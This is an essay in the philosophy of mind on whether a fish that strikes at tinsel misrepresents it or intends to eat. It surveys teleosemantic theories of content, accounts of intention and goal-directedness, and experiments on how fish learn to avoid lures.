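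Paul Pietroski invented a case that makes the consumer theories look worse. Creatures called kimu are prey to the snorf, which hunt at dawn in the valleys. A mutation gives some kimu a brain state that red things cause, and they like being in that state. They climb a hill each morning to see the red sunrise and so escape the snorf, which is the only reason the mutation spreads. On Millikan's theory, the state means "no snorf here". Pietroski argues that it surely means "red", since a kimu might never have seen a snorf and would walk straight into a crowd of them if someone planted a red flag there.

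Papineau replies that this intuition relies on details missing from the story. If the kimu could use what they see for various purposes, such as finding apples or avoiding blood, the content would have to be a condition that served all of those purposes, and "red" might well be that condition. If the state only sends them uphill, away from snorf, "no snorf" is less absurd. By the same reasoning, if the fish's signal also helped it keep up with its silvery shoal-mates and avoid collisions, food would be the wrong condition for most of the signal's uses. "Small, bright, moving thing" would fit better, even on a consumer theory. A fish with this more flexible vision would therefore not be mistaken in what it *sees*. If it mistook tinsel for food, the error would have to lie in some further state.

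Frogs are probably not like that. Papineau cites work suggesting that separate channels of visual information guide a frog's snapping, its steering around obstacles and its jumps away from looming threats, and that brain damage can remove one of these abilities while sparing the others.

### Describing and commanding at once

The strike signal is also supposed to make the fish do something. Millikan (1995), in *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, begins with an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. A grocery list can be directive, for a shopper to follow, or descriptive, a record of what the shopper has bought. If the list and the bag don't match, the mistake is in the bag when the list is directive and in the list when it is descriptive. Millikan proposes that some representations are both directive and descriptive, and names them after the two-headed animal in the Doctor Dolittle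 stories.

Millikan's simplest example is a hen's food call. The call brings the chicks to the food, and this works only if there is food, so it means both "come here and eat" and "there is food here". It leads the chicks straight to the spot, without their first forming a belief about food, consulting a desire to eat, and working out what to do. For this reason she thinks that such "pushmi-pullyu" representations are more primitive than a description and a command joined together. An animal that uses pure descriptions must be able to combine them with goals, which takes some capacity for inference.

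The strike signal looks like a good candidate for a state that both describes and directs. Its descriptive content would be "food there", which is false of the tinsel. Its directive content is less clear, because the signal is supposed to bring about a series of effects. The fish has carried out the command if it is "strike there", but not if it is "catch food there". So even a single, very simple state could support both the description of the fish as mistaken and the description of it as having done what it set out to do, without the fish having a belief or a desire.

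Artiga argues in *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* that the pushmi-pullyu idea can't separate simple minds from complicated ones within the standard theory. In that theory, as Artiga sets it out, every representation has a consumer whose function is to produce some effect. The pushmi-pullyu account adds that a signal commands whatever it is supposed to make its consumer do. Artiga concludes that all representations, including those in human thought, would then be commands as well as descriptions. If this is right, anyone who says that the fish lacks pure beliefs needs a different reason, such as the missing inference.

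| Theory | What the strike signal represents | Does tinsel make it false? |
|---|---|---|
| Crude causal theory | Prey, tinsel, or anything else that causes it | No, and nothing else could |
| Dretske, with the learning requirement | Nothing definite, unless the fish can learn new ways to detect prey | No definite answer for an inborn response |
| Millikan | Food there, now | Yes |
| Papineau | Prey in that direction | Yes |
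| Neander | A small, bright, moving thing there | No |
| Pushmi-pullyu | "Food there" together with "strike there" or "catch it" | The description is false; a command cannot be |

Millikan's, Papineau's and Neander's theories all depend on ancestry. On these theories, the accidental copy of the fish, which has no ancestors, would have a strike signal with no content, so its first bite at the tinsel could not involve misrepresentation. Philosophers who reject this conclusion have combined teleosemantics with other accounts of function. Bence Nanay, for example, holds that a trait has a function if performing it *would* contribute to the organism's fitness, which gives the copy functions and contents from the start. But this account of function has drawn heavy criticism.

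### Toads and cardboard worms

Jörg-Peter Ewert ran the best-known experiments on how such animals recognise prey, using toads. He moved cardboard shapes in a circle round a toad and counted how often it turned to follow them. He varied the shapes' size, proportions and direction of movement. The toads turned often to follow a narrow strip moving lengthwise, as a worm crawls, and up to a point they turned more often for a longer strip. They rarely or never turned when the same strip moved broadside. They also turned to follow small squares, but as the squares got bigger, the toads lost interest and began to shrink away.

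The two strips were alike in size and colour, so "small, dark, moving thing" is only a rough label for what a toad's visual system picks out. Anyone who accepts Neander's theory needs a description that combines shape and direction of movement, and would find it through experiments like Ewert's. That description may not be precise, because the toads' responses came in degrees. If a long strip draws more turns than a short one and a small square draws some, it is hard to say exactly which shapes would make the toad's signal false.

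The experiments can't show whether the signal means "food" or "thing of such-and-such a shape". None of the cardboard was edible, so Millikan can say that every turn towards it came from a false signal. Neander can say that the turns towards worm-like strips came from true ones. Both would expect the same number of turns, so testing more shapes would not settle the question.

*How Frogs See the World* (2012) objects to settling the matter by intuition and proposes an empirical test of theories of content. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Neander and Peter Schulte have both argued that Millikan's theory fits badly with mainstream research on perception. According to that research, vision represents an object's surface features before anything deeper, such as whether the object is good to eat, but on Millikan's theory some simple animals represent only the deeper property.

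This is better evidence than an intuition about imaginary creatures, but consumer theories can account for some of it. Papineau points out that much of the visual system produces states that other parts of it use. A mechanism that detects edges passes its results to one that constructs whole objects, and this works only if the edges are really there. So the early states represent edges on consumer theories as well as on Neander's. The theories still differ about the last state before the strike, which the muscles use. If a frog or a fish goes from a pattern of light to a lunge in very few steps, there may be no separate state to represent the surface features, and Millikan's answer is hardest to reconcile with the science in this case.

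### When food and glint always came together

Fodor thought that no appeal to selection could settle what the frog's signal means. Suppose that in the frogs' ponds all flies, and only flies, were small, dark, moving things. Every snap at a fly would also have been a snap at a small, dark, moving thing, so both would have benefited the frog equally, and we could describe the detector's function either way. But if the content depends on how we choose to describe the function, the theory has not explained content in terms of natural facts.

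Real ponds have plenty of specks that aren't flies, and selection can act on the difference when a frog wastes effort on the specks. The objection is more interesting if we assume, unrealistically, that no frog ever caught a speck that wasn't a fly. Papineau replies that a frog gains nothing by catching a speck of dirt. If no frog ever caught one, this has to be a claim about what explained the frogs' success. That still seems good enough, as it did for the red coat with the fur lining. Flies fed frogs because they were nutritious, and would have fed them just as well if they had been pale.

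Neander can break the tie too, but in the other direction, because smallness, darkness and movement explain why the frog's detector became active and nutrition does not. Both sets of properties helped to cause the trait's spread, at different stages, and would have done so even if they had often occurred separately. So Fodor's imaginary coincidence is not the main difficulty.

Neander illustrates the general problem with antelopes. An altered form of haemoglobin takes up more oxygen, which lets the antelopes climb higher and reach better summer pasture, which makes them healthier and more likely to breed. Selection favoured the haemoglobin for all of these effects, so picking out one as its function requires a rule. Papineau takes his rule, that a component's specific function is its most immediate one, from Neander's 1995 paper. Neander used it to conclude that the frog's signal means "small,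 black thing", but Papineau concludes that it means "flying insect" because he applies the rule to the whole prey-catching system, whose immediate job is to catch prey. The detector's own immediate job might well be to respond to things that look a certain way. So the rule can't settle what the signal means until we know which component's function determines its content.

Others have tried to combine the candidates. Nicholas Agar proposes that the frog's signal means "small, dark, moving frog food". Manolo Martínez thinks it refers to something like "fly", the natural kind that explains why smallness, darkness and nutrition so often occur together. If the fish's signal had either kind of content, it would be false when tinsel triggered it. Artiga, in *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, argues that none of the existing solutions works and offers a version of teleosemantics based on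 explanation.

It may be better to accept some indeterminacy, as Daniel Dennett does. Papineau once did so for animals without beliefs and desires, but changed his mind because of the idea of specific functions. Karl Bergman compares the indeterminacy in the frog's case to vagueness. There may be no fact about whether a man with thinning hair is bald, but some men clearly are and others clearly aren't. If the strike signal is like this, it is true on every serious candidate for its content when the fish sees a minnow, and false when a seizure in the fish's brain sets it off in empty water. Tinsel falls in between, so there would be no definite answer to whether the signal is false of it. That seems plausible for a signal with only one use, but it would be much less plausible for a fish that could see the same glint as a possible meal on one occasion and as a shoal-mate on another.

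### Working as designed and getting it right

A different objection is that none of this amounts to truth and falsity. John Haugeland distinguished between an information carrier working properly and getting things right, and thought that biology could account only for the former. Toribio (2008), in *Normativity*, quotes his example of an insect-eating bird. Its species evolved where most yellow butterflies were poisonous and most others were not, and it has a mechanism for detecting and avoiding yellow ones. One day a healthy bird, in good light, rejects a rare yellow butterfly that is harmless. Haugeland saw no grounds for saying that the bird mistook it for a poisonous one, or for calling it a mistake if the bird accepts a rare poisonous orange butterfly. He thought the response could mean only what sets it off in normal birds in normal conditions, which is yellow.

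Neander would accept the premise about what sets off the response, and her theory agrees that the bird's visual state is correct. But a consumer theory need not accept that premise. On such a theory, the state that guides avoidance represents poison, because avoiding yellow butterflies helped the bird's ancestors by keeping them from eating poison. That state is false of the harmless yellow butterfly, even though every part of the bird is working. The orange butterfly differs slightly because the avoidance mechanism never responds to it, and so produces no state that could be false. If there is an error, it is in whatever state leads the bird to eat, which presumably represents food.

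Toribio also thinks that Haugeland is wrong to deny that a properly functioning system can misinform. She compares the bird to a person who falls on her own front steps because an optical illusion makes twelve steps look like ten. Her eyes are working as they should, but she still misrepresents the number of steps. Toribio calls such cases mindless misrepresentation. In her view, biology has not explained culpable error. For example, Joe, a trained logician, knows that London is larger than Paris and has just learned that Paris is larger than St Louis, yet he asserts that St Louis is larger than London. Joe should have done better, because he can be asked for his reasons and could see for himself that they don't support what he said. Nobody can say that of the bird, or of the fish if its strike signal isn't connected to anything else it knows.

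Tyler Burge raises a related objection. He regards biological explanations of how a sense functions as different in kind from psychological explanations in terms of accuracy. On this view, evolution rewards practical success, which may not require truth. Papineau considers several cases in which false beliefs seem to bring practical success. A thirsty monkey sets off for a stream that has dried up, and happens upon a pool on the way. Its false belief led to water only by luck, and not by fitting behaviour to the way things are, which is what beliefs are for. A harder case is an inflated belief about one's own popularity, which might have been useful *because* it is false, if it stops people from giving up. Papineau allows that such a belief has the function of keeping up morale, but thinks it also has the ordinary function of guiding action, which it can perform only if it is true. For example,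 someone who enters a popularity contest to win the prize needs to be popular. This answer works if one can say, without circularity, which of a state's functions fixes its content. Papineau chooses the one that serves whatever goals are currently active, which is at least a principled choice.

Burge also objects that teleosemantics attributes representations too widely. It implies that even plants and bacteria have them, though he thinks these representations explain nothing that causes and functions don't already explain. Some teleosemanticists accept this implication and argue that such representations are explanatory. Schulte instead proposes a stricter test, taken from Burge's own work. A sensory system represents only if it has constancy mechanisms, which keep track of a feature such as size while the stimulation changes. For example, a minnow twice as far away casts an image half as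 wide. If the strike signal responded only to image size, a large piece of tinsel far away would trigger it as well as a small piece nearby, and on this test the signal would represent nothing. If the fish allowed for distance, the signal would pass the test. An experimenter could therefore help settle whether the fish is even capable of a visual error by changing an object's size and distance together.

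Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin press a further version of the objection, which Mann and Pain (2021) divide into two demands in *Teleosemantics and the hard problem of content*. One is that a representation must be capable of being true or false. Hutto and Myin argue that adding a function to a correlation doesn't meet this demand. Mann and Pain reply that Millikan's theory bases content on the condition a signal must match for its consumer to do its job in the usual way, not on correlation. A signal can fail to match that condition on a given occasion, however well or badly such signals correlate with anything. This seems right, and it explains why a strike signal that is usually false can still mean "food".

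The other demand is that a representation present its object in a certain way, as someone might think of the same planet as the morning star or as the evening star. Mann and Pain don't claim that teleosemantics meets this demand, but argue, following Millikan, that it doesn't have to, because there are other ways to explain how a person can fail to realise that two thoughts are about the same thing. That may be enough for a theory of truth and falsity, but intention requires more, because an agent intends an end under a description that its own states supply. If the strike signal doesn't present the tinsel in any particular way, it could be false without supplying a description under which the fish intends to catch something.

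## Intention: what an agent must have beyond a function

Even if the strike signal means "food there" and is false of the tinsel, the fish may not intend to eat. An intention is an agent's commitment to an end, and it has three features that a function can lack. First, it belongs to the whole agent and not to a part. If a woman intends to catch the 8.15 train, her legs have functions, but they don't intend to catch anything. Second, it aims at an end under some descriptions and not others. The woman doesn't intend to catch the dirtiest train on the line, even if the 8.15 is the dirtiest. Third, it leads the agent to choose means based on what the agent believes. If the woman believes that the road is flooded, she will leave home early, even if the road is dry.

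Commitment distinguishes an intention from a wish. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that, on Michael Bratman's influential account, intentions settle questions and help people coordinate what they do later. Someone who finds Poughkeepsie and Daytona Beach equally attractive for a holiday can stop deliberating once she intends to go to Daytona Beach, and can then book a hotel there, provided she doesn't keep reopening the question. A fish needs nothing so elaborate to intend to catch a minnow, but if the minnow slips behind a rock, the fish has to stay committed long enough to swim round it.

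### Acting under a description

Anscombe identified intentional actions as those to which the question "Why?" applies, in the sense that asks for the agent's reason. In her example, a man is moving his arms up and down to operate a pump. He is operating the pump to pump water, and he is pumping the water because it is poisoned and he wants to kill the people in the house, which he thinks will bring world peace. If he were asked why he was pumping water and replied that he hadn't been aware of doing so, then he wasn't pumping it intentionally, though he might still have been moving his arms intentionally.

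The strike's functions also form a series, but the fish need not understand how the steps are connected. The man understands each step as a way of taking the next, whereas the strike's effects form a series because each helped to bring about the next in the fish's ancestors. A fish also can't answer "Why?", but Anscombe held that animals still act intentionally, though they lack the language that lets people express an intention separately from acting on it.

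Steward (2022), in *Animal Agency*, asks whether a bird building its first nest has any conception of the eggs and chicks to come, and whether, if it has none, it can really intend to build a nest. The answer seems to depend on which end we mean. A bird that knows nothing of chicks can't intend to house them, but it might still intend to make a cup of moss and grass. That would be easier to believe if the bird noticed and corrected faults in the cup. In zebra finches, males bring most of the material and females modify the males' work. Hill, Oderberg and colleagues (2025), in *Mistakes in action*, predict that the females are correcting it against an internal standard, but nobody has yet tested this.

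### Movements that belong to the animal

Harry Frankfurt compared a spider walking across the ground with one whose legs a child pulls through the same movements with strings. Only the first spider moves its own legs. Frankfurt saw the same contrast between raising your arm and having someone lift it for you. Steward points out that we can recognise the first spider as an agent without knowing whether it has beliefs or intentions. By the same test, a fish that lunges at tinsel is acting, unlike one that an angler drags in on a line.

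Frankfurt also held that an agent must guide a movement while it is happening, and a case of Davidson's shows why. A climber is holding another man on a rope and wants to be rid of the weight. He knows that loosening his grip would achieve this, and the thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens. His belief and his want caused the movement they gave him reason to make, yet he didn't loosen his grip intentionally. One suggestion is that his hands were not responding to what the task required. If the rope had been stickier, he would not have adjusted how he let go.

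Guidance by the whole animal is necessary for an intention but not sufficient. People absent-mindedly scratch an itch or fiddle with their jewellery, and Steward counts these as actions even though the person doesn't intend them. A spider's walk might also be an unintended action. *Mind and Reality*, a set of lecture slides, raises the question of whether we are sure that spiders lack intentions. Portia spiders might have them, because they take detours to reach their prey even when this means losing sight of it, and they seem to scan the ground first. But according to Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, experiments suggest that the spider chooses its direction at each moment by a rule of thumb about the horizontal lines in view, rather than planning its route. If this is right, the spider guides its legs along the detour but never chooses the detour as a means of reaching the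 prey.

### Goal-directed without an intention

In the middle of the twentieth century, philosophers such as Richard Braithwaite and Ernest Nagel tried to define goal-directed behaviour without mentioning minds, using the properties of plasticity and persistence. A system has plasticity if it can reach the same end by different routes and from different starting points. It has persistence if it adjusts to stay on course when something disturbs it. Nagel's example was the water content of human blood, which the body keeps at about 90% however much a person drinks or sweats.

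Passing this test isn't enough for an agent to have an intention. A homing missile passes it easily, since it can turn, climb or dive to follow an evasive aircraft, yet nobody needs to credit the missile with an intention. A thermostat barely passes, since it can only switch the boiler on and off. The fish passes too if it corrects its lunge when the tinsel swings away, or approaches from another side when a weed is in the way.

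Persistence isn't necessary for an intention either. Okasha notes that people often pursue a goal only briefly, or give it up when the first attempt fails. A man can intend to learn the piano and still quit after one lesson.

The test also has trouble identifying the goal. When the fish meets tinsel, it always gets a bite and never a meal, so an observer who looks only at outcomes would conclude that its goal is to bite. But by that method, no animal could have a goal that it never reaches. Okasha gives the example of a salmon swimming home to a stream that has dried up. He thinks no version of the analysis can yet allow for such failures, pick out a single goal, and also exclude a marble that rolls to the bottom of a bowl. He suggests looking inside the system for a state that represents the goal and helps to produce the behaviour. If the cases have no such state in common, he thinks people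 may simply be projecting goals onto them.

Functions and goals can differ even in very simple animals. The philosopher Larry Wright proposed that when plankton move up and down in the water during the day, their goal is to keep the light around them constant, while the movement's function is to get oxygen. Okasha replies that the benefit is probably avoiding predators rather than getting oxygen, but accepts that a behaviour's function can be something that merely accompanies its goal.

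Biologists sometimes describe a function as something the animal wants. They may say that worker honeybees eat eggs laid by other workers because they want the queen's offspring reared instead. Okasha thinks the bee doesn't really want anything, but that this way of talking is useful because an organism's traits mostly contribute to one overall end, its fitness. The traits have functions, and we ascribe the goal to the organism as a whole. This description doesn't fit an ant infected with a liver fluke, which climbs a blade of grass every evening and clamps itself to the tip, where a sheep may eat it. The climb helps the fluke, which needs to get into a sheep, but does nothing for the ant. When a biologist says that the fish "wants to feed", this may likewise mean only that its strike has the function of feeding it.

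Hill and colleagues define goal-directedness by the possibility of mistakes instead. On their view, a goal-directed activity can start too late, go on too long or respond to the wrong thing. Organisms are liable to respond to the wrong thing because they rely on markers. For example, the platelets that start a blood clot detect a short, repeated sequence of amino acids on collagen, a protein that wounds expose. A fatty plaque in an artery can present the same sequence without a wound, and the resulting clot may block the artery. Similarly, a glint is a marker for prey, and tinsel glints too. But blood doesn't intend to clot, and Hill and colleagues deliberately leave open whether a goal-directed system has an intention, or even a goal.

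A mistake is a failure to meet some standard. The philosophers Matthen and Levy objected that Nagel would have to say an immune system that attacks the body's own cells has the goal of destroying them. Hill and colleagues reply that its goal is still to destroy infectious agents, and that the attack is misdirected because the system can't tell the markers on the body's cells from those of an infection. This seems right, but the standard here is what the organism needs to survive. A missile that chases a flare fails by its makers' standard, and a fish that bites tinsel fails by the standard of what keeps fish alive. The fish fails by a standard of its own only if it was after food, and whether it was is the question we are trying to answer.

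### Why a function does not entail an intention

The argument that an animal can have the function without the intention goes as follows.

1. An agent's own states determine which end it intends, if it intends any.
2. The history of selection among an animal's ancestors determines the function of its inborn behaviour.
3. An animal can have ancestors with the right history but lack the states.
4. Therefore, an animal's behaviour can have a function even if the animal intends neither the corresponding end nor anything else.

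The first two premises are not enough, because things with different causes can still always occur together. The third premise rules this out, and one real case, such as the blink, is enough to establish it. The escape response that tentacled snakes exploit is another case. It involves the fish's whole body, so it avoids the objection that a blink involves only a part of the person, and it is too quick for the fish to choose it based on where it takes the snake's head to be.

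The first premise requires only that some state in the fish represent the end and guide what the fish does. Teleosemantics seems to threaten this premise, because if ancestry determines what a state in the fish's brain represents, the fish's present states alone don't determine what it intends. But a state can meet the requirement even if ancestry helps to give it its content. Without any such state, the fish's strike would still have a function.

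The first premise must also cover how an agent's states connect to what it does. In an example from the *Stanford Encyclopedia*, Larry goes to Gus the Barber because he wants a haircut. He might also have wanted cream soda and believed that Gus sold it. Either desire would explain the trip, but he went for the haircut. Davidson thought the difference could only be that this desire, with the matching belief, caused him to go. Others think it is a matter of what Larry would have done if Gus had stopped cutting hair or run out of soda. On either view, which desire he acted on depends on facts about Larry, not about his ancestors.

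Daniel Dennett's view of the mind is a more radical challenge. Dennett holds that to have beliefs and desires is to behave in ways that others can usefully explain and predict by attributing them. Almost anything can be treated this way. His example is a lectern, whose behaviour we could predict by supposing that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, though we would learn nothing new. If Dennett is right, patterns in an agent's behaviour, rather than separate inner states, determine what it intends. But these patterns still depend on what this agent does or would do, so the function can be present without them.

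The second premise is true only on the selected-effects account. But the conclusion is no less plausible on the causal-role and organisational accounts, because the heart has the function of pumping blood on both accounts, and it intends nothing.

An agent can also have an intention without the corresponding function. At a Christmas party, a woman chooses to bite a strip of tinsel because she thinks it will make her friends laugh. She intends to bite tinsel under exactly that description, but biting tinsel didn't help her ancestors survive. Perhaps joking has some function, such as keeping friends, but she need not be thinking of that, and she might do the same in front of strangers she'll never see again. Millikan, who denies a sharp line between biological purposes and intentions, could say that the bite has a derived function of amusing people, but the bite would then get this function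 from the woman's intention.

All this leaves open whether the fish intends to eat. The strike's function may even be some evidence that the fish does, since selection can get animals fed by making them want food.

### When belief and desire earn their place

Many different beliefs and desires could explain a single strike. The fish may have wanted food and taken the tinsel for food, or wanted to get warm and taken the tinsel for a heater. Bennett (1990), in *How is Cognitive Ethology Possible?*, calls this way of explaining behaviour "libertine" and thinks it worthless, because explaining what the animal does today in no way limits how one can explain what it does tomorrow. He would tie the animal's beliefs to what it can sense, and assume that its basic desires change slowly or for visible reasons, such as a full stomach. The heater explanation would then have to fit the fish's behaviour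 in warm water too.

In *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, Bennett proposes that we are entitled to explain behaviour by belief and desire only when this unites a set of behaviours that no single mechanism explains. A thermostat that keeps a room near 68 degrees Fahrenheit does not meet this condition, because a switch that closes at 66 degrees and opens at 70 explains everything it does. Similarly, if a simple causal link between a fly's position and the movement of a chameleon's tongue explains every flick of the tongue, Bennett thinks the chameleon does not act on a belief about how to get the fly.

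A different animal might seek food by running, climbing, digging or keeping still, in response to many different sights, sounds and smells. These occasions may have nothing physical in common, but on each one the animal had evidence that some movement would bring it food. Bennett adds that grouping them this way supports predictions we couldn't otherwise make. Someone who knows what the animal wants can predict that it will go after a rabbit somehow. A physiologist who could predict its movements almost perfectly might still be unable to say whether they would end in a catch.

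Bennett (1991), in *How to read minds in behavior*, considers an animal that gives an alarm call whenever a dark patch fills at least 1% of a clear sky. The call may be a fixed response to the patch, or the animal may think that a predator is nearby. To find out which, experimenters should vary the circumstances. If dozens of different stimuli produce the call, and all they share is that each is evidence of a predator, this supports the view that the animal has the belief. But if a faint smell that people can't detect was present every time, a fixed response to that smell would be the simpler and better explanation.

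If the fish's only way of getting food is to lunge at small, bright, moving things, then under Bennett's rule it has no beliefs or wants, and the bare-response description is right. The mistaken-meal description would be much more plausible if the fish also followed ripples, dug where the gravel smelled of worms, and waited under the keeper's hand at feeding time. Bennett's rule also allows for errors, because the situation only has to seem to the fish like others in which a bite would bring food.

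Christopher Peacocke objects that, under the rule, a creature with only one way of catching flies can't have intentions. Bennett replies that a single movement is enough if a wide variety of clues can prompt it. If one kind of stimulus always prompts one kind of movement, he sees no reason to credit the creature with thoughts, and this seems fair. He also treats this as a matter of degree. He thinks it is permissible, but not very good, to describe an animal with a few separate mechanisms in terms of belief and desire.

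A more serious problem is that selection can unify behaviour too. A fish might have fifty inborn reflexes, each with its own trigger and movement, which all spread because they brought food. No single mechanism explains all fifty, and the best summary is that the fish does what is likely to feed it. By Bennett's rule, there would be a fairly good case that this fish wants food. Yet the reflexes may have nothing in common except their function, and if a new sign of food appeared, such as a bell before each feeding, the fish would ignore it. New behaviour would help a great deal here, although Bennett thinks it is less important than Dennett supposed. A fish that learned to come to the bell, and could then use what it had learned in several ways, would be hard to describe as a bundle of reflexes.

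Many scientists would start by assuming that the fish has no beliefs or wants, on the principle that one should always prefer the explanation that attributes less to an animal. Bennett accepted this principle for years, but by 1991 he regarded it only as advice. He says it is good advice because most minds on our planet happen to be simple. When two explanations predict different behaviour, we can choose between them by finding out what the animal does.

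### Davidson on error and language

Davidson set a much higher standard. For him, acting intentionally is acting for a reason, which requires beliefs, and only a creature with the concept of belief can have beliefs. In "Rational Animals" (1982), he argued for this last claim using the example of surprise. Suppose he believes that there is a coin in his pocket, empties the pocket and finds no coin. To be surprised, he must notice that what he believed was false. He must therefore distinguish how things are from how he took them to be, and to understand that difference is to have the concept of belief. Davidson thought that creatures get this concept by communicating with one another about a world they share, which requires language. Animals without language would then have no beliefs, and so no intentions.

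On this view, a fish that jerked back from the tinsel might be startled but couldn't be surprised. The argument has at least two weak points. Surprise in Davidson's sense may well require the concept of belief, but it doesn't follow that every belief does. A creature might mistake something for food without being able to think about its own error. Davidson also admitted that he didn't know how to prove that only language can provide the idea of objective truth.

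Some of his critics argue that acting for a reason requires less than he supposed. Susan Hurley holds that animals can have reasons that don't involve concepts. Elisabeth Camp and Eli Shupe accept that an agent must represent means and ends separately, but think an animal could do this by tracking its own states without having thoughts about them. Others argue that some animals can do what the sceptics say they can't. Kaufmann, for instance, argues that chimpanzees plan well enough to satisfy Bratman's account of intention.

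Davidson's requirement also has awkward consequences for people. Much of what we do intentionally is habitual and involves no thoughts about our thoughts. And if infants can't act until they have the concept of belief, it is hard to explain how they acquire that concept. Bennett argues that we can tell someone's noises mean something only because we can find out, independently of language, some of what he thinks and wants. If that is right, language can't be what makes it possible to have thoughts and wants. The *Stanford Encyclopedia* reports that few philosophers now deny that animals can act, though they still dispute what kind of agency animals have.

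Davidson was right to connect belief with error, but an animal doesn't have to understand that it was wrong, or think about truth at all, to change what it does because its last attempt failed. The fish that keeps biting the tinsel doesn't appear to make even this kind of change.

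## How learning and planning turn a response into an intended act

A fish may stop striking at tinsel for reasons unrelated to wanting food. The response may weaken with repetition, or the fish may learn that nothing good follows that glint. Psychologists have designed experiments to tell such changes apart, mostly with rats but sometimes with fish. We can arrange the possibilities in steps: a fixed response, habituation, association, habit, action guided by the value of its outcome, planning, and reflection on one's own ends.

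### Fixed responses and habituation

In a fixed response, a certain stimulus sets off a certain movement, and experience makes no difference. The textbook example is the male three-spined stickleback, which turns red underneath in spring and drives other males from its territory. In the 1930s, Niko Tinbergen and his colleagues showed these males dummy fish. The males often attacked crude lumps with red undersides but rarely attacked lifelike models without a red belly. If a fish's strike at tinsel is also a fixed response, the fish will bite anything of the right size, brightness and speed for as long as someone trails it through the water.

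Later researchers who repeated Tinbergen's tests did not always find that red provoked more attacks, so sticklebacks may be less simple than the textbooks suggest. Researchers can also use the dummies to find out what triggers an attack, but that doesn't tell them whether the fish can learn. A male that attacks a red dummy the first time he sees it might ignore it by the hundredth.

In habituation, a response weakens when a harmless stimulus keeps recurring, and recovers after a rest or when the stimulus changes. A habituating fish would gradually strike less at the tinsel, then strike again if someone swapped it for a strip of another colour. It wouldn't need to remember whether its strikes had produced food.

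Cod can lose interest quickly. Nilsson and Torgersen (2010), in *Exploration and learning of demand-feeding in Atlantic cod*, introduced a trigger that farmed cod could bite and pull. A pull delivered food in half of the groups and nothing in the other half. All the groups pulled often at first, apparently out of curiosity, but the rate then fell by about 7% a minute, halving roughly every ten minutes. The rewarded cod began to pull more often than the unrewarded ones only after three hours, and they kept doing so for the rest of the nine-day experiment.

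The paper concludes that researchers cannot tell whether fish have learned about the reward by studying only the rewarded fish, because several things change their rate of pulling at once. Similarly, to show that a fish lost interest in tinsel because it had learned from the lack of food, one would need to compare it with a second fish that found food on a similar strip and kept biting.

### Learning what the tinsel predicts

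Learning by association means learning that one thing goes with another. A fish, for example, could learn that a flat, crinkled glint never comes with food, or that a thin line above a piece of bait comes with a hook.

Most of the evidence about lures concerns hooks. The Dutch biologist J. J. Beukema reported in 1969 that many carp in artificial ponds became almost impossible to catch after a single capture, and he later found an effect a year after hooking. *Reexamining one-trial learning in common carp* retested this claim and found no evidence that carp avoid hooks for more than seven months. Klefoth and colleagues (2013) also found that carp became harder to catch as fishing went on. Domesticated mirror carp were easier to catch than scaled carp, which the researchers attribute to the mirror carp eating more and foraging more boldly. So a fish that keeps taking lures may have learned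 as much as its neighbours but be more willing to take risks.

Takahashi and Masuda (2021), in *Angling gear avoidance learning in juvenile red sea bream*, point out that Beukema didn't check whether the carp he had caught were still hungry, and stress can put a fish off its food. They therefore kept 22 young sea bream in separate tanks and offered each one pellets before every trial to make sure it wanted to eat. Once a day for 28 days, they then gave 11 of the fish a piece of krill on a hook. A fish that took it spent at least 30 seconds out of the water. The other 11 were given krill on a hook with the point cut off.

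Five of the hooked fish avoided capture after being caught once, and the other six after being caught twice, although all of them still ate the pellets. But every fish took the hook again within 13 days, and each was caught three to eight times in all.

Takahashi and Masuda then tested what the fish had learned to avoid. All 11 ate pellets next to the fishing gear, and all 11 ate loose krill, but only one ate krill attached to a line. Two months later, five of the ten remaining fish still refused krill on a line. The fish that refused had learned to avoid the combination of krill and line, rather than all krill or all food near the gear. A fish would have to learn a similar distinction to avoid tinsel and still catch minnows.

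The closest real case to the tinsel is probably that of pike caught on a spinner, an artificial lure. Beukema (1970) fished a pond of tagged pike with a spinner and with small live fish. Once the spinner had caught about half of the pike, it caught very few more, and it rarely caught the same pike twice. Live bait worked as well as ever, even on pike that had already taken it. Fish'n Canada's *Do Fish Learn from Being Caught?*, an angling site's account of the study, adds that a small change to the spinner, such as a new colour for its band, made it much more effective again. This suggests that the pike had learned about that particular spinner. They may have gone on taking live bait because a hooked minnow looks just like a free one, or because they ate free minnows between captures and so kept learning that minnows are good to eat.

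A fish caught on a hook goes through much more than one that bites tinsel. Experiments on cod have produced conflicting evidence about which part of being caught teaches them to stay away. *Physiological and Behavioural Responses to Noxious Stimuli in the Atlantic Cod* reports that Fernö and Huse, in an earlier study, attributed the learning to the hook itself. In the paper's newer experiments, a hook through the lip produced only bouts of head-shaking, so exhaustion and exposure to air may matter more. Either way, a pike that soon learns to avoid a painful spinner might be much slower to learn to avoid a harmless strip of tinsel that doesn't feed it.

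Fish can learn without pain, though. In *Wild fish use visual cues to recognize individual divers* (2025), Tomasek, Soller and Jordan describe wild sea bream in the Mediterranean that learned to follow a diver who fed them. When she and a second diver, who never fed them, swam off in different directions, the fish came to prefer her, but only while the divers wore different gear. Fish can also learn from one another. *Fishy culture in a changing world*, a review of social learning in fish, describes hatchery salmon that watched trained salmon attack live prey. After six days, all the watchers had learned to do the same, while only about half of the salmon with no trained companion had eaten any live prey.

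These fish all learned something about their surroundings, but it doesn't follow that they did anything *in order to* get food. A dog that has learned where its dinner appears will salivate when it reaches that place, but it isn't salivating to get the dinner.

### Habits, and what a meal is worth

A habit forms when rewards strengthen a movement in a certain situation, until the situation alone triggers the movement. Unlike association, a habit depends on what the animal itself has done. A fish whose lunges at glints have often brought it food would lunge at the next glint without thinking of a meal.

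Millot, Nilsson and colleagues (2012), in *Evaluation of self-feeders as a tool to study diet preferences*, observed cod changing a learned behaviour after it stopped producing food. Each of four tanks held 14 cod and two feeders, and a fish could release food from either feeder by pulling a string. After two weeks, the researchers emptied the feeder that each tank had used more. The cod took between one and eight days to switch to the full feeder. Over the next two weeks, the cod in an average tank still pulled the empty feeder's string 14 times a day, compared with 21 times for the full one.

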